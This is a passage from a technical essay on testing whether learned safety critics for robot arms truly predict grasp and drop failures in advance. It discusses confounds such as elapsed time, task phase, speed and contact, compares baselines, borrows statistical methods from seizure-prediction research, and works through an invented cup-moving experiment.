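The twin adds another uncertainty because it models movement and appearance but not contact forces. Ahmed and Begum found that the twin predicted success for 8 percent of real grasp failures. They suggest the critic may be too optimistic near contact, which is when a warning about a bad grasp would be most useful.

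Despite these problems, the reported effect on the real robot is very large. In 50 runs per condition, the success rate rose from 25 to 100 percent for candy picking and from 20 to 100 percent for moving the object. The 25 percent figure can't be exact, since it would mean 12.5 successes in 50 runs. Nor can the 23.3 percent reported in simulation, which would mean 46.6 successes in 200 runs. A rounding error or a misreported number of runs would not account for an improvement this large, but it makes the exact counts unreliable.

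### Why fewer failures do not prove foresight

Suppose TAIL-Safe corrects an action and the robot picks up the candy. Without the correction, the robot might have missed the grasp half a second later, three seconds later or not at all. Because no failure occurred, there is no failure time from which to measure lead time, and the recording could look the same whether the correction was useful or a false alarm.

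The correction can also help when the timing of the alarm carries no information. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without intervention. The critic intervenes in a share d of these and in a share f of the runs that would have succeeded. If an intervention rescues a share r of the failing runs and ruins a share c of the good ones, then

failure rate with the critic = p · (1 − d · r) + (1 − p) · f · c

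A safety score can reduce failures without predicting them. If a policy fails in 75 percent of runs, and a correction rescues 80 percent of those runs but ruins 5 percent of the others, triggering the correction in every run would cut failures to about 16 percent. TAIL-Safe's policy was about this weak, and its correction moves actions towards successful examples, which could help at almost any moment. Ahmed and Begum did not test the same correction at random times.

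A critic that predicts failures well can also raise the failure rate when it intervenes. Suppose a policy fails in 10 percent of runs, and the critic intervenes in 90 percent of the failures and 10 percent of the successes. If its interventions rescue one in ten of the failing runs they interrupt but ruin eight in ten of the successful ones, the failure rate rises from 10 to 16 percent. Similarly, one software agent's results got 26 points worse when a language-model critic with an AUROC of 0.94 was allowed to intervene.

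TAIL-Safe's ablation shows that a safety critic can predict failure well but be much worse at preventing it. According to the project page, removing the training term that gives the critic a clear slope lowered its AUROC for whole trajectories only from 0.993 to 0.984, but successful recoveries fell from 100 to 20 percent. In another test, a plain classifier had an AUROC of 0.987 but corrected only 6.9 percent of unsafe actions because its output was almost flat. Success in that test meant that a reference version of the critic gave the corrected action a positive value, not that the robot completed the task.

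Failures that still happen with the critic in control can be timed, but they are a biased sample. They include cases where the alarm came too late, the correction was too weak or the critic did not detect the danger. Measuring lead time only on these failures would probably underestimate how early the critic can warn.

The runs without a filter would be more informative. Ahmed and Begum's reported success rates imply nearly 80 failures on the real robot with the correction switched off, and Nakamura and colleagues recorded 11 spills with the weak policy alone. If the critic's value were logged during such runs without acting on it, every failure would have a failure time and, if there was an alarm, an alarm time. Ahmed and Begum show one uncorrected example in which the value stays negative until the attempt fails, but neither study reports the distribution of lead times across these failures.

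## When ordinary motion looks like a warning

A critic's value can drop before every failure without giving any warning, because it may drop in successful attempts too. Suppose a robot picks up a cup in 100 recorded attempts and drops it in 20. The critic's safety value is normally 0.9, dips to 0.5 whenever the gripper closes, and then recovers. A badly held cup always falls 0.8 seconds after the gripper closes.

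An alarm set at 0.6 sounds about 0.8 seconds before each of the 20 drops. If the robot needs 0.6 seconds to respond, the timely share is 100 percent. But the gripper also closes in the 80 successful attempts, so the alarm sounds in those too. Only 20 percent of alarms precede a drop, which is the same as the failure rate. The 0.8 seconds is how long a badly held cup takes to fall after the gripper closes, so it doesn't measure how early the critic recognised a bad grip.

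In 20 out of 20 cases, the value is lower in the last second before the drop than in the rest of the same failed rollout. But the same dip occurs during gripper closings that end well, so a test for warnings needs to compare drops with those closings, not just with other moments in failed rollouts.

Discounting alone can make even an exact critic's score worsen as a risky moment approaches, whether the attempt succeeds or fails. A regular dip like this therefore doesn't prove that the critic was badly trained.

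### Elapsed time

Failed attempts often last until the time limit, while successful ones stop when the task is done. A safety score that steadily worsens over time therefore ends up worse in the failures, whatever the robot is doing.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this effect can be in the LIBERO-Spatial task set by counting replans, the points at which the policy generates new actions. The median was 13 replans in successful rollouts and 28 in failed ones. The count alone separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 1.000.

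The researchers then kept only the first five replans of each rollout, so that detectors could no longer use its length. On these shortened recordings, four failure detectors had AUROCs of 0.480, 0.444, 0.539 and 0.629, where guessing gives 0.5. Five replans cover less than half of a typical successful rollout, so some mistakes probably came later, and a detector could still respond to those. But a high AUROC on the full recordings isn't evidence that it does when simply counting replans works just as well. Li and colleagues call episode length the baseline that every detector must beat, though they did not check whether other published detectors beat it.

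Under some scoring rules, an alarm that simply goes off at a fixed time can score well. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* counts an alarm at any timestep of a failed rollout as a correct detection. If every failed rollout lasts longer than every successful one, an alarm set to go off just after the longest success detects every failure under this rule, with no false alarms.

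A clock baseline is easy to add. The analyst sets an alarm at a fixed time, chosen on held-out rollouts to match the critic's false alarm rate, and compares their timely shares. In the cup example, if the gripper always closes 3 seconds into the attempt, an alarm set for 3 seconds goes off 0.8 seconds before every drop and gives the same false alarms as the critic.

Another remedy, which statisticians call a risk-set comparison, is to compare rollouts only while they are still running. For example, it compares a failed attempt's score at 10 seconds only with the 10-second scores of successes that have also lasted that long. This removes the advantage that longer rollouts have, but the comparison group shrinks as successes finish. The last ones left are unusually slow, and no comparison is possible after the longest success ends.

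Few published studies include a baseline that uses only time. Examples are the replan count, the wrench-task forecaster that used only elapsed time, and the time limit that *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* compares with its monitor. None of these studies tests a safety critic.

Some studies include an even simpler baseline that always predicts failure. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) compares this baseline with the *SAFE* detector and improved versions of *SAFE*, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. On a real Franka arm running the π0 policy, always predicting failure had an F1 of 0.73. *SAFE* averaged 0.41 over nine alarm settings, and the best of the improved versions averaged 0.58. No version reached 0.73 at any setting. With a second policy, π0-FAST, always predicting failure scored 0.77, *SAFE*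 0.75 and the full SAFECAST method 0.81.

This is partly because the F1 score doesn't count successful rollouts in which the monitor correctly raises no alarm. When more than half of the rollouts fail, as they did here, a monitor that always raises an alarm scores well. That monitor would be useless to an operator, but if a detector can't outscore it on the chosen measure, the result is little evidence that the detector works.

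### Task phase

Most tasks have stages, such as reaching, grasping, lifting and placing, and a score can have a different normal level in each. If failures tend to follow one stage, the score's normal level in that stage looks like a warning.

Ahmed and Begum's test of equal weights shows how large this effect can be. With the same fixed weight for visibility, recognisability and graspability, their margin labelled all 270 rollouts unsafe, including the 152 successes. As in the cup example, the verdict never varied, so its accuracy was the share of rollouts that failed, 43.7 percent.

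With fixed weights, a normal grasp looks like a loss of the target because the hand hides the object. The learned weighting puts most of the weight on visibility during the approach and shifts sharply towards graspability near contact.

Training a critic on the worst future margin spreads this mistake to earlier moments. If the margin turns negative at every grasp, every moment before it also gets a negative label. This probably explains why the equal-weight version classified only 154 of 8,133 safe moments (1.9 percent) as safe, even though the hand hides the object for only part of each attempt.

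The result reflects the fixed threshold at zero more than the information in the scores. With equal weights, the margin still had an AUROC of 93.5 percent for whole rollouts, so it usually ranked failures as more dangerous than successes. If the margins for failures and successes followed bell curves of equal width, a better threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 86 percent. With the learned weights, the margin classified 268 of 270 rollouts correctly, but the network may have been trained on these same recordings.

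Learned weights can also hide a real problem. A network that has learned to ignore poor visibility near the grasp may ignore it even when the gripper has knocked the object out of view.

Phase matching addresses this directly by comparing a failed rollout with successes at the same stage of the task instead of at the same elapsed time. In the cup example, the analyst aligns all 100 attempts at the moment the gripper closes. If the value falls to 0.5 in both groups, the dip is not a warning. If it falls to 0.5 in successes and 0.4 in failures, the extra drop of 0.1 is worth investigating.

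Phase matching needs a reliable way to recognise each stage. A gripper's opening is easy to log, but detecting that the object is securely held usually requires a simulator or a labelling program. Some failed attempts also never reach the stage being compared. In one example from *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, the arm hovers above the table while the policy's internal signal for moving down switches on and off. This attempt has no grasp to align with those in other attempts, and the unusual delay is the evidence of failure. Comparing only matching stages would discard that evidence, so it makes sense to also report how late each stage began.

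Retries cause a similar difficulty. If a robot needs four gripper closings to succeed, the fourth is not a fair match for a failed first attempt. The analyst can match first attempts with first attempts, but there may be very few fourth attempts to compare.

Time-varying thresholds are a partial substitute. They misjudge slow successes, and they lose their advantage if the timing of the dip varies a lot. Suppose the gripper closes anywhere between 3 and 6 seconds, and each dip lasts half a second. At a typical moment in that window, one in six successes is in its dip, so the average value is about 0.83 and the standard deviation about 0.15. Because every success still drops to 0.5 at some point, the threshold has to stay below 0.5 throughout the window to avoid false alarms, just as a fixed threshold would.

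Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) rejected time-dependent thresholds in *VLA-FAIL* for a similar reason. Episode lengths in one of their real-robot tasks, which involves a drawer, varied too much for the method to apply.

### Speed and acceleration

Fast movement changes many of the signals that a monitor uses. Camera images blur and differ more from one frame to the next, a world model's predictions can have larger errors, and two plans for the same movement can differ more. If the robot speeds up shortly before the stage at which it tends to fail, any of these changes can look like a warning.

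A simple check is to run the same path at several speeds with an object that can't fall, such as one bolted to the gripper. If the score worsens with speed, some of its changes in normal operation probably reflect speed too.

One of the two detectors in VLA-FAIL corrects for speed directly. It measures how much consecutive action chunks disagree about the same future moments, then divides by how far the robot plans to move:

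score = average over directions of (gap between the two plans / planned movement)

The gap is the mean absolute difference between the hand positions in the old and new chunks. The planned movement is the range of positions in the new chunk over the same period, which the paper uses as a measure of speed. A gap of 2 millimetres gives a score of 0.02 if the hand is about to travel 10 centimetres, and 0.2 if it is about to travel 1 centimetre. Seligmann and colleagues argue that the same mismatch is more serious in a slow, precise movement than in a fast one.

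They tested the correction on two VLAs, X-VLA and π0.5, in simulation and in six real-robot tasks. Their main measure rewards alarms that are both early and right, and lower is better. Averaged over the tasks, the results are:

| Setting | Policy | Without speed correction | With speed correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | X-VLA | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Simulation | π0.5 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Real robot | X-VLA | 0.23 | 0.21 |
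| Real robot | π0.5 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The correction clearly helped in one of the four cases and made little difference in the others. In simulation, it worsened the π0.5 result on two of the four task groups. In the real drawer task with X-VLA, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.90 to 0.83.

Dividing by speed can also inflate the score when the robot is nearly still. If the planned hand movement is half a millimetre and noise makes the plans differ by one millimetre, the score is 2, ten times the score for the careful movement above. The team therefore sets a fixed minimum for the divisor. When they set it too low on a real stacking task, performance dropped sharply. Even with a sensible minimum, the correction could exaggerate the scores of ordinary grasps, because robots tend to slow down for them. Speed correction therefore works best together with phase matching.

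The detector's smoothing also affects lead time. Each new score is 90 percent the previous score and 10 percent the latest measurement, so after a sudden change the score takes about seven replans to move halfway to the new level. If the robot replans twice a second, that is more than three seconds.

The measure in the table counts only precision above what a monitor would reach by raising an alarm at the first step of every rollout. That is a sensible floor, but a monitor that uses only elapsed time can easily beat it. If half the rollouts fail and every success ends 40 percent of the way to the time limit, such a monitor would score 0.20. That is about as good as the real-robot results for X-VLA, although the numbers aren't strictly comparable because the failure rates and task lengths differ. Seligmann and colleagues also chose not to mark when each failure began, because a policy that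 can retry has no obvious point of failure. Their results therefore can't show whether the alarms came before the mistakes.

### Contact and a hidden object

When the fingers touch an object, force readings jump, the joints slow down and the image of the scene changes, whether the grasp is good or bad. A score that responds to any contact will worsen shortly before most drops, because the robot has to grasp an object before it can drop it.

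To check whether ordinary contact affects the score, a laboratory can log it while the robot makes harmless contact, such as pressing its closed fingers against a fixed block. If the score worsens as much as it does before a drop, contact alone explains the change. A score passes this check if it worsens only when the force pattern is unusual for a grasp.

The hand can also hide the object from the camera, as in TAIL-Safe's equal-weight test. This happens at the same point in every attempt, and the critic's input then no longer shows that the object is safe. One check is to hold a card between the camera and a securely gripped object. If the value drops, the drop reflects the lost view. Adding a second camera on the other side of the table would test whether the value stays high when the object remains visible.

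Losing sight of an object can also be a real danger, because the policy often depends on the same camera as the critic. If covering the camera makes the policy fail more often, a lower value is correct. The card test therefore needs to measure both how much the value drops and how many more attempts fail.

### Recognising the disturbance

Researchers often disturb the robot to get enough failures, for example by covering part of the camera image. A detector can then do well by recognising the disturbance.

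In Mahato and Ren's experiment, 83 of 100 rollouts failed with a black rectangle over the image, compared with 43 of 100 without it. Across both conditions, a detector that only recognised the rectangle would catch 66 percent of the failures and raise false alarms in 23 percent of the successes, giving it an AUROC of 0.71 before the robot moved.

Mahato and Ren's main result avoids the simplest form of this problem because it ranks moments within failed rollouts that all had the rectangle. The rectangle's constant presence can't by itself separate late moments from early ones, although what it hides changes as the arm moves. They also compared the best probe with a cruder score based only on the difference between the average failed and average successful rollout. The probe's AUROC lead fell from 0.32 to 0.05 when they shifted the camera image, so most of its advantage was specific to the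 original test.

They conclude that the probe responds to more than the rectangle, since it stayed above chance without the rectangle. But they note that it could still be detecting poor image quality in general. Rollouts in which the disturbance changes the image but the robot succeeds would help test this. The colour change caused no failures, so it could have shown whether the probe raises alarms for a harmless change.

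Rajaprakash and colleagues include both failed and successful disturbed rollouts when they train and calibrate their detector. This makes disturbance a less reliable clue to failure, but it is still a clue if disturbed rollouts fail more often than ordinary ones. In their simulated training data for OpenVLA, 44 percent of disturbed rollouts failed, compared with 18 percent of ordinary ones. Balancing failures and successes within each kind of disturbance would remove this shortcut.

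### A motion-only rival

Checking each of these effects separately is slow, and several usually occur at once. When a gripper closes, the arm slows down, the fingers make contact and the hand hides the object. A motion-only model deals with them together by asking how well anyone could predict failure without the critic:

1. Train a small model to predict failure from the joint positions, speeds, accelerations, gripper opening and elapsed time.
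2. Train a second model on the same inputs plus the critic's score.
3. Set both to the same false alarm rate on held-out rollouts, then compare their timely shares on new ones.

The difference in performance between the two models shows how much the critic adds. In the original cup example, the critic adds nothing because the dip in its value can be predicted from the gripper opening. If the value falls further in failures than in successes, the second model performs better.

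Small experiments can't measure this difference precisely. Suppose the motion-only model flags 12 of 20 failures in time, and the second model flags the same 12 and three more. If the two models were equally good, all three disagreements would still favour the second model by chance one time in eight.

Published motion-only baselines are even rarer than clocks, and Ahmed and Begum do not compare their critic with one. The closest result for manipulation comes from a humanoid robot. Nefzer and Asfour, in *Early Failure Detection in Humanoid Manipulation*, recorded 165 attempts by the robot ARMAR-DE to grasp and lift unfamiliar objects from clutter. They trained decision trees, which classify by a short series of yes-or-no questions, on different sensors in the hand and wrist:

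| Sensor | Best accuracy | Point in the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Finger encoders | 96.97% | 50% |
| Distance sensor in the palm | 84.85% | 55% |
| Force sensor in the wrist | 93.94% | 75% |
| All sensors | 93.94% | 35% |

The finger encoders give only three numbers: how far the thumb is bent, how far the index finger is bent, and the position of the mechanism that moves the other three fingers. They probably work because fingers that close on nothing, or only on an edge, end up in an unusual position. A critic that needs cameras and a large network should outperform these three readings.

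The 96.97 percent accuracy is uncertain because the test set held only about 33 attempts, one fifth of the recordings. That is 32 correct out of 33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 84 to nearly 100 percent. The force sensor and the combination each got only one fewer attempt right. Nefzer and Asfour also tried 21 points in the attempt and other ways of sampling the recording, and report the setup that did best on the test set. They do not give the share of attempts that failed, so readers can't compare the accuracy with that of a monitor that always gives the same answer.

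The halfway point also isn't a lead time, because the fingers may already have closed badly by then. An attempt runs from the start of the reach until the hand arrives at its final height, and one recorded cause of failure, closing the hand too early, happens before the lift. The classifier may therefore be detecting a mistake that has already happened, although there could still be time to put the hand back and try again.

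### When motion causes the failure

Adjusting for motion can also remove a real warning. A loose box on a flat tray starts to slide when the tray's horizontal acceleration exceeds the friction coefficient times gravity. With a coefficient of 0.3, the limit is about 2.9 metres per second squared. A score that rises as the tray approaches this limit is responding to the cause of the fall. If an analyst subtracts everything that acceleration can predict from the score, nothing remains and the score looks uninformative. The network that Shangguan and colleagues trained for their tray depended heavily on joint speeds, which may be reasonable for fast lifting.

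In the cup example, the gripper closes the same way in good and bad attempts, so that motion can't show which attempt will fail. But the tray's acceleration can show this if it is higher in the runs that end in a fall. Phase matching keeps this information because it compares a fast swing with slower swings at the same point in the movement. Comparing the critic with a motion-only model gives the critic no credit for this information, because the motion-only model can use the acceleration too.

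An operator deciding whether an alarm is useful should compare its timely share with its false alarm rate, regardless of whether the alarm relies on speed, images or other information. To find out whether the critic adds anything, a researcher has to compare it with the motion-only model.

A critic can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose it flags 80 percent of falls in time, with false alarms in 5 percent of successful runs, and an alarm based on acceleration alone does the same. The warning is useful, but it doesn't require a critic. The acceleration alarm needs less computation and is easier to check. It can also use the policy's planned actions, so it may sound before the arm starts the dangerous swing.

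The critic would add information that acceleration alone doesn't provide if the robot carried boxes made of different materials. Boxes with friction coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5 start to slide at about 2.9 and 4.9 metres per second squared. An alarm that uses only acceleration must be set for the more slippery box, so it sounds needlessly when the robot accelerates the less slippery one at 4 metres per second squared. A critic that could recognise the material from the camera image would avoid this false alarm and still warn about the more slippery box.

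## A test that would show whether the warning is real

A laboratory could check for all of these effects in a single hardware experiment. The design proposed below combines steps from robotics with methods from epilepsy research, where scientists faced the same problem with scores computed from brain signals.

Around 2000, several groups reported that they could predict epileptic seizures from an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, in some cases more than 20 minutes ahead. Winterhalder, Maiwald and colleagues object in *The seizure prediction characteristic* (2003) that most of these studies used a few short recordings from just before seizures and little or nothing from other times. They tested one published method on 582 hours of recordings from 21 patients, which included 88 seizures. With the maximum false alarm rate set between 1 and 3.6 a day, the method predicted only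 21 to 42 percent of the seizures. Andrzejak, Chicharro and colleagues write in *Seizure prediction* (2009) that the early results had still not held up.

### Decisions before the first rollout

In the proposed experiment, a robot arm moves plastic cups from a table to a rack. Before collecting any test data, the team writes down:

- the failure event: the cup leaves the gripper before it reaches the rack
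- the intervention: the arm stops and lowers the cup to the table
- the minimum lead: 0.6 seconds
- the longest lead that counts: 5 seconds
- the false alarm limit: 5 percent of successful rollouts
- the results that would count for and against the critic

The two limits on lead time correspond to two periods that Winterhalder and colleagues define. The seizure prediction horizon is the minimum time by which an alarm must precede a seizure to count as predicting it, which leaves time for treatment. The seizure occurrence period follows, and the seizure has to start within it. For the cups, the horizon is 0.6 seconds and the occurrence period is the next 4.4 seconds. An alarm 0.3 seconds before the drop is too late. The team separately reports alarms that come too early to count, such as one 12 seconds before the drop.

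Epilepsy researchers have never agreed on the best occurrence period. According to *Removing artefacts and periodically retraining improve performance*, they have often searched through many lengths for the best one, which is typically between 30 and 60 minutes. A robotics team that chose its occurrence period after seeing the failures could pick whichever length made the critic look best.

The order of the remaining steps also matters. *Testing statistical significance of multivariate time series analysis techniques* (Schelter, Winterhalder and colleagues, 2006) first fixes both periods and the highest acceptable false alarm rate, then sets the threshold on recordings far from any seizure, and only then counts the predicted seizures. The robotics team can likewise set its threshold on 99 held-out successful rollouts, then freeze the policy, the critic, any smoothing and the threshold.

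Freezing everything prevents a team from picking the best result after the fact. In *Measure profile surrogates*, Kreuz, Andrzejak and colleagues (2004) suspect that many claims about seizure prediction came from picking the best parameter, measure, electrode or patient in this way. In their own example, the final result was the best of 288 values. A robotics team can similarly pick the network layer, the discount or the camera. If it tries 20 useless versions of a score, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of passing the test, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass.

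Schelter and colleagues calculate how quickly such choices weaken the evidence. In their example, a method compares pairs of electrodes in a patient with five seizures. With more than 44 electrodes, there are so many pairs that even predicting all five seizures would not be statistically significant.

The critic must also be tested on rollouts that were not in its training data. Mahato and Ren list what their own experiment would have needed, including new starting states, separate tests on new tasks and random seeds, and failure times that someone has checked. The cup experiment follows that list. All steps of a rollout stay together in either the training data or the test data, and some cup positions and some tasks appear only in the test data. The team reports results on new tasks separately, since the false alarm limit may not hold for them.

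### Logging the score without acting on it

During the test, the critic runs in shadow mode, so every alarm has an observed outcome unless someone stops the robot. Other monitors can be tested on the same log, and therefore on the same failures as the critic.

For each score, the log needs to record when the camera took the image and when the score was ready, so the team can measure the delay. The team should also check that the critic doesn't slow the policy down. If both share a processor, running the critic could change how the robot moves.

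Letting failures happen is acceptable only if they do little harm. The team can use unbreakable cups with the same weight and surface as the real ones, put a foam mat under the arm and limit the gripper's force. The operator keeps a stop button but doesn't see the score, because a rising score might prompt them to stop the robot early.

Some failures should arise naturally and others from a disturbance, such as a slippery sleeve on the cup. The team uses a pilot run to choose a sleeve that makes about half the attempts fail, so that detecting the sleeve isn't enough to predict a drop.

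Two people then mark the failure onset from the video, without seeing the score or each other's marks. The clips include successful rollouts, so the two can't assume that each one contains a failure. The team also reports how far apart the two people's marks usually are.

Finally, the team replays ten failures to find the last moment when stopping the robot would still have helped, as Shangguan and colleagues did with their tray. It draws the ten at random before looking at the scores, because choosing failures with early alarms would make the critic look more useful than it is.

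### How often random alarms look right

An alarm can precede a failure by chance. Winterhalder and colleagues calculate how often this happens when alarms come at random moments:

share of events predicted by chance = 1 − e^(−alarm rate × window length)

Alarms set without using the EEG can still "predict" most seizures. With one alarm an hour and an occurrence period of 50 minutes, random alarms predict 57 percent, and evenly spaced alarms predict 83 percent because no two fall in the same window.

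The same formula applies to robots. Mahato and Ren's best probe averaged 3.32 warnings per rollout with normal camera images. In a rollout of 300 steps, an assumed length, a monitor that raised alarms at random at that rate would have at least one in a given 15-step window about 15 percent of the time. If any alarm before a failure at step 200 counted, the chance would be 89 percent.

Small samples make chance successes more likely. If random alarms predict each failure with probability p, the chance that they predict at least k of K failures is

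Σ from j = k to K of (K choose j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(K−j)

In an example from Schelter and colleagues, random alarms have a probability p of 0.5 of predicting each of five seizures. They predict at least one seizure 97 percent of the time and all five about 3 percent of the time. In one of the study's four patients, a method reached a sensitivity of 60 percent at some settings, which was no higher than the critical value for random alarms at those settings.

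The cup experiment counts only the first alarm in each rollout, which makes random alarms easy to beat. A monitor that raises one alarm at a random moment in 5 percent of rollouts will warn of at most about 5 percent of failures. It is still worth including as a check on the analysis. If it appears to warn of 30 percent of failures, the counting rule counts too many alarms as warnings.

### When uninformative alarms beat random ones

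Beating random alarms doesn't prove that a score predicts anything. Andrzejak and colleagues showed this with 100,000 simulated patients, each with 15 seizures spaced 2 to 14 hours apart. Their predictor raised no alarms for about 7 to 10 hours after each seizure, then raised them without any information about the next one. It still beat random alarms at the 5 percent significance level in almost 80 percent of the patients.

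The predictor succeeded because its alarms came late in the interval between seizures, when the next seizure was more likely to be close. The benchmark averaged the alarm rate over the whole interval, including the early period without alarms, so it underestimated how many alarms would fall just before a seizure by chance.

A robot critic can have the same advantage if its score is steady during the reach and noisy after the grasp. Suppose a rollout lasts 20 seconds, the gripper closes at 10 seconds and the cup drops at 18. An alarm at a random moment in the rollout has a 22 percent chance of falling between 5 and 0.6 seconds before the drop. An alarm at a random moment after the grasp has a 44 percent chance, even if the score contains no information about the cup.

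Epilepsy researchers address this with surrogates, artificial versions of the data that break the suspected link between alarms and seizures but keep other patterns. *Testing the null hypothesis of the nonexistence of a preseizure state* (2003) introduced seizure time surrogates, which leave the score unchanged and move the seizures, for example by shuffling the intervals between them. Kreuz and colleagues keep the seizure times and rearrange the score, preserving the distribution of its values and much of the similarity between neighbouring values, so each surrogate resembles a real recording. Andrzejak and colleagues shuffle the alarm times. Once their surrogates also had the long gap in alarms after each seizure, the uninformative predictor beat all of them in only 4.0 percent of patients, close to the intended 5 percent.

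A laboratory has many rollouts of the same task, so it can swap alarm times between them. Shuffling the intervals between failures wouldn't work for most robots, because a rollout usually ends soon after its first failure. The laboratory measures each alarm from a shared moment, such as when the gripper closes, and swaps the "no alarm" entries too. Swapping only within a task keeps differences between tasks from affecting the result. All recordings should run to the same time limit, even after a drop, because otherwise short rollouts could contribute only early alarms.

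Swapping alarms among all rollouts tests whether the alarms are linked to failures at all. If a critic's value dips whenever the gripper closes, every rollout has an alarm at the same point, so swapping them changes nothing and the critic fails the test.

The second test checks the timing of alarms by swapping them only among the failed rollouts. Suppose the critic detects difficult starting positions and raises an alarm two seconds after each grasp in those rollouts. It can pass the first test, because most of its alarms occur in rollouts that fail. But swapping alarms among failures leaves its timely share unchanged, so the second test gives no evidence that it can predict when the cup will drop. This test can't separate good critics from bad ones if every drop comes at the same time after the grasp, because even a perfect critic's alarms would then be interchangeable.

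With 19 shuffles, a critic whose alarms have no such link has a 5 percent chance of scoring better than all of them. A computer can easily run 999 shuffles for a more precise answer. If the team has picked the best of several critics, it must pick the best again after every shuffle, as Kreuz and colleagues insist. The shuffled results then benefit from the selection as much as the original result did.

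Andrzejak and colleagues also suggest a simple plot for finding patterns that the shuffles should preserve. For the cups, the plot would show the time from the grasp to the alarm and from the alarm to the drop. If alarms come 0.9 to 1.1 seconds after every grasp but anywhere from 0.5 to 6 seconds before the drop, their timing is tied to the grasp rather than the drop.

### An invented data set

Suppose the experiment produces 90 test rollouts, of which 30 fail. Without the slippery sleeve, 18 rollouts fail and 48 succeed. With it, 12 fail and 12 succeed. The critic's first alarms in the 30 failures are as follows:

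| First alarm | Failures |
|---|---|
| More than 5 s before the drop | 1 |
| 2 to 5 s before | 6 |
| 1 to 2 s before | 11 |
| 0.6 to 1 s before | 7 |
| Less than 0.6 s before, or after the drop | 3 |
| No alarm | 2 |

The critic gives a timely warning in 24 of the 30 failures, or 80 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 90 percent. If the robot needed one second to respond, the warning would be in time in only 17 of the 30 failures, or 57 percent.

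The pooled figure doesn't show that the critic warned in time of all 12 failures with the sleeve but only 12 of the 18 natural ones. For natural failures, the interval runs from 44 to 84 percent, so the true share could be below half.

None of the 60 successful rollouts has an alarm, which is just enough to support a limit of 5 percent on the false alarm rate, but not 1 percent. If the true rate were 4.9 percent, 60 successful rollouts would still all pass without an alarm 5 percent of the time.

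Fifteen of the 24 timely alarms came before the failure onset marked by the annotators. The other nine came after the cup had started to slip but early enough for the arm to lower it. These nine are useful, but they detected a mistake quickly rather than predicting it.

In the replays, the alarm comes before the last useful stop in eight of ten failures. This supports a minimum lead of 0.6 seconds, but with only ten failures, the confidence interval for that proportion runs from 49 to 94 percent.

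The shuffling test is easy to pass here because all 28 alarms occurred in rollouts that failed. If the alarms were assigned at random to the 90 rollouts, only about nine of the 30 failures would get one, and some of those alarms would come too late.

Whether we can credit the critic with the warning depends on how well the competing methods perform. The following table shows two possible outcomes in which the critic's results are identical.

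| Monitor | Outcome A: failures warned in time | Outcome A: false alarms | Outcome B: failures warned in time | Outcome B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 24 of 30 | 0 of 60 | 24 of 30 | 0 of 60 |
| Random alarms | 1 of 30 | 3 of 60 | 1 of 30 | 3 of 60 |
| Clock | 5 of 30 | 3 of 60 | 9 of 30 | 3 of 60 |
| Motion-only model | 12 of 30 | 2 of 60 | 23 of 30 | 2 of 60 |
| Motion-only model plus critic's score | 25 of 30 | 2 of 60 | 24 of 30 | 2 of 60 |

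In outcome A, adding the critic's score raises the number of timely warnings from 12 to 25. Suppose the model with the critic's score catches 14 failures that the motion-only model misses, and misses one that the motion-only model catches. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in a thousand experiments.

To put an interval on the gain, the analyst draws 30 whole rollouts at random from the original 30 failures, allowing repeats, calculates the gain and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results run from about 23 to 63 percentage points. Resampling individual steps would make the interval far too narrow, because it would treat the 9,000 scores from 30 failures of 300 steps each as independent, when neighbouring scores are nearly the same. If ten of the failures came from the same badly placed cup, even whole rollouts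 would not be independent, and the analyst should resample by starting position.

In outcome A, the critic gives a useful warning that contains information the arm's motion and the clock do not. The team would still need more natural failures before relying on the critic in normal operation.

In outcome B, adding the critic's score to the motion-only model catches only one more failure. If the larger model catches three failures that the motion-only model misses, and misses two that the smaller one catches, the interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 points worse to 17 points better. The critic warns just as early as in outcome A, but the motion-only model gives nearly all of the same warnings. Perhaps the cups fall mostly during fast swings, which can be detected from joint speeds alone. The 80 percent timely share is therefore no evidence that the critic is better than a motion-only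 alarm. The critic might still add something, since the interval includes a gain of 17 points, which would matter.

With thirty failures, the test can detect only a fairly large advantage. Even if the larger model does better in every case where the two models disagree, a two-sided test needs at least six such cases to reach significance at the 5 percent level.

### Runs that an operator stops

Operators sometimes stop a rollout before its outcome is clear. Nobody knows whether it would have failed, so it should not be counted as a failure or a success. Discarding these rollouts can bias the results, because operators tend to stop the attempts that look worst. Using the stop time as the failure time is also wrong, because that is when the operator reacted.

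The simplest honest way to handle rollouts that the operator stops is to calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose the operator stops eight rollouts in addition to the 90. If all eight would have failed without a timely alarm, the timely share falls from 80 to 63 percent (24 of 38). If all eight would have failed with a timely alarm, it rises to 84 percent (32 of 38). If all eight would have succeeded but had an alarm at some point, the false alarm rate is 12 percent (8 of 68), so eight stops are enough to leave in doubt whether the rate is within the 5 percent limit.

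The log can narrow these ranges. If an alarm sounded three seconds before the operator intervened, for example, its lead time cannot be less than 0.6 seconds. The team should also record why the operator stopped the robot. If the cup was tilting, the stop probably prevented a failure, but a stop made because someone walked into the room is little evidence about the cup.

On a task where some alarms must trigger the intervention, the computer can select those alarms at random. If half of the rollouts with alarms continue without intervention, the analyst can observe how they end and count each one twice to represent the interrupted rollouts. Comparing the two groups also shows how many failures the intervention prevents. The sample is smaller, however, because the analyst sees the outcome without intervention for only half of the alarms.

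### The cost of collecting enough failures

The time needed depends mainly on how often the policy fails. If a rollout takes 30 seconds and resetting the scene takes a minute, a robot completes 40 rollouts an hour, so the 90 test rollouts take a little over two hours. With a policy that fails 5 percent of the time, collecting 30 natural failures takes about 600 rollouts, or 15 hours. At 1 percent, it takes about 3,000 rollouts, or 75 hours.

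The interval narrows slowly as the team records more failures. With 80 timely warnings in 100 failures, it still runs from 71 to 87 percent. Confirming a low false alarm rate also takes many rollouts. The team needs about 300 successful rollouts with no false alarms to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of successful rollouts have one.

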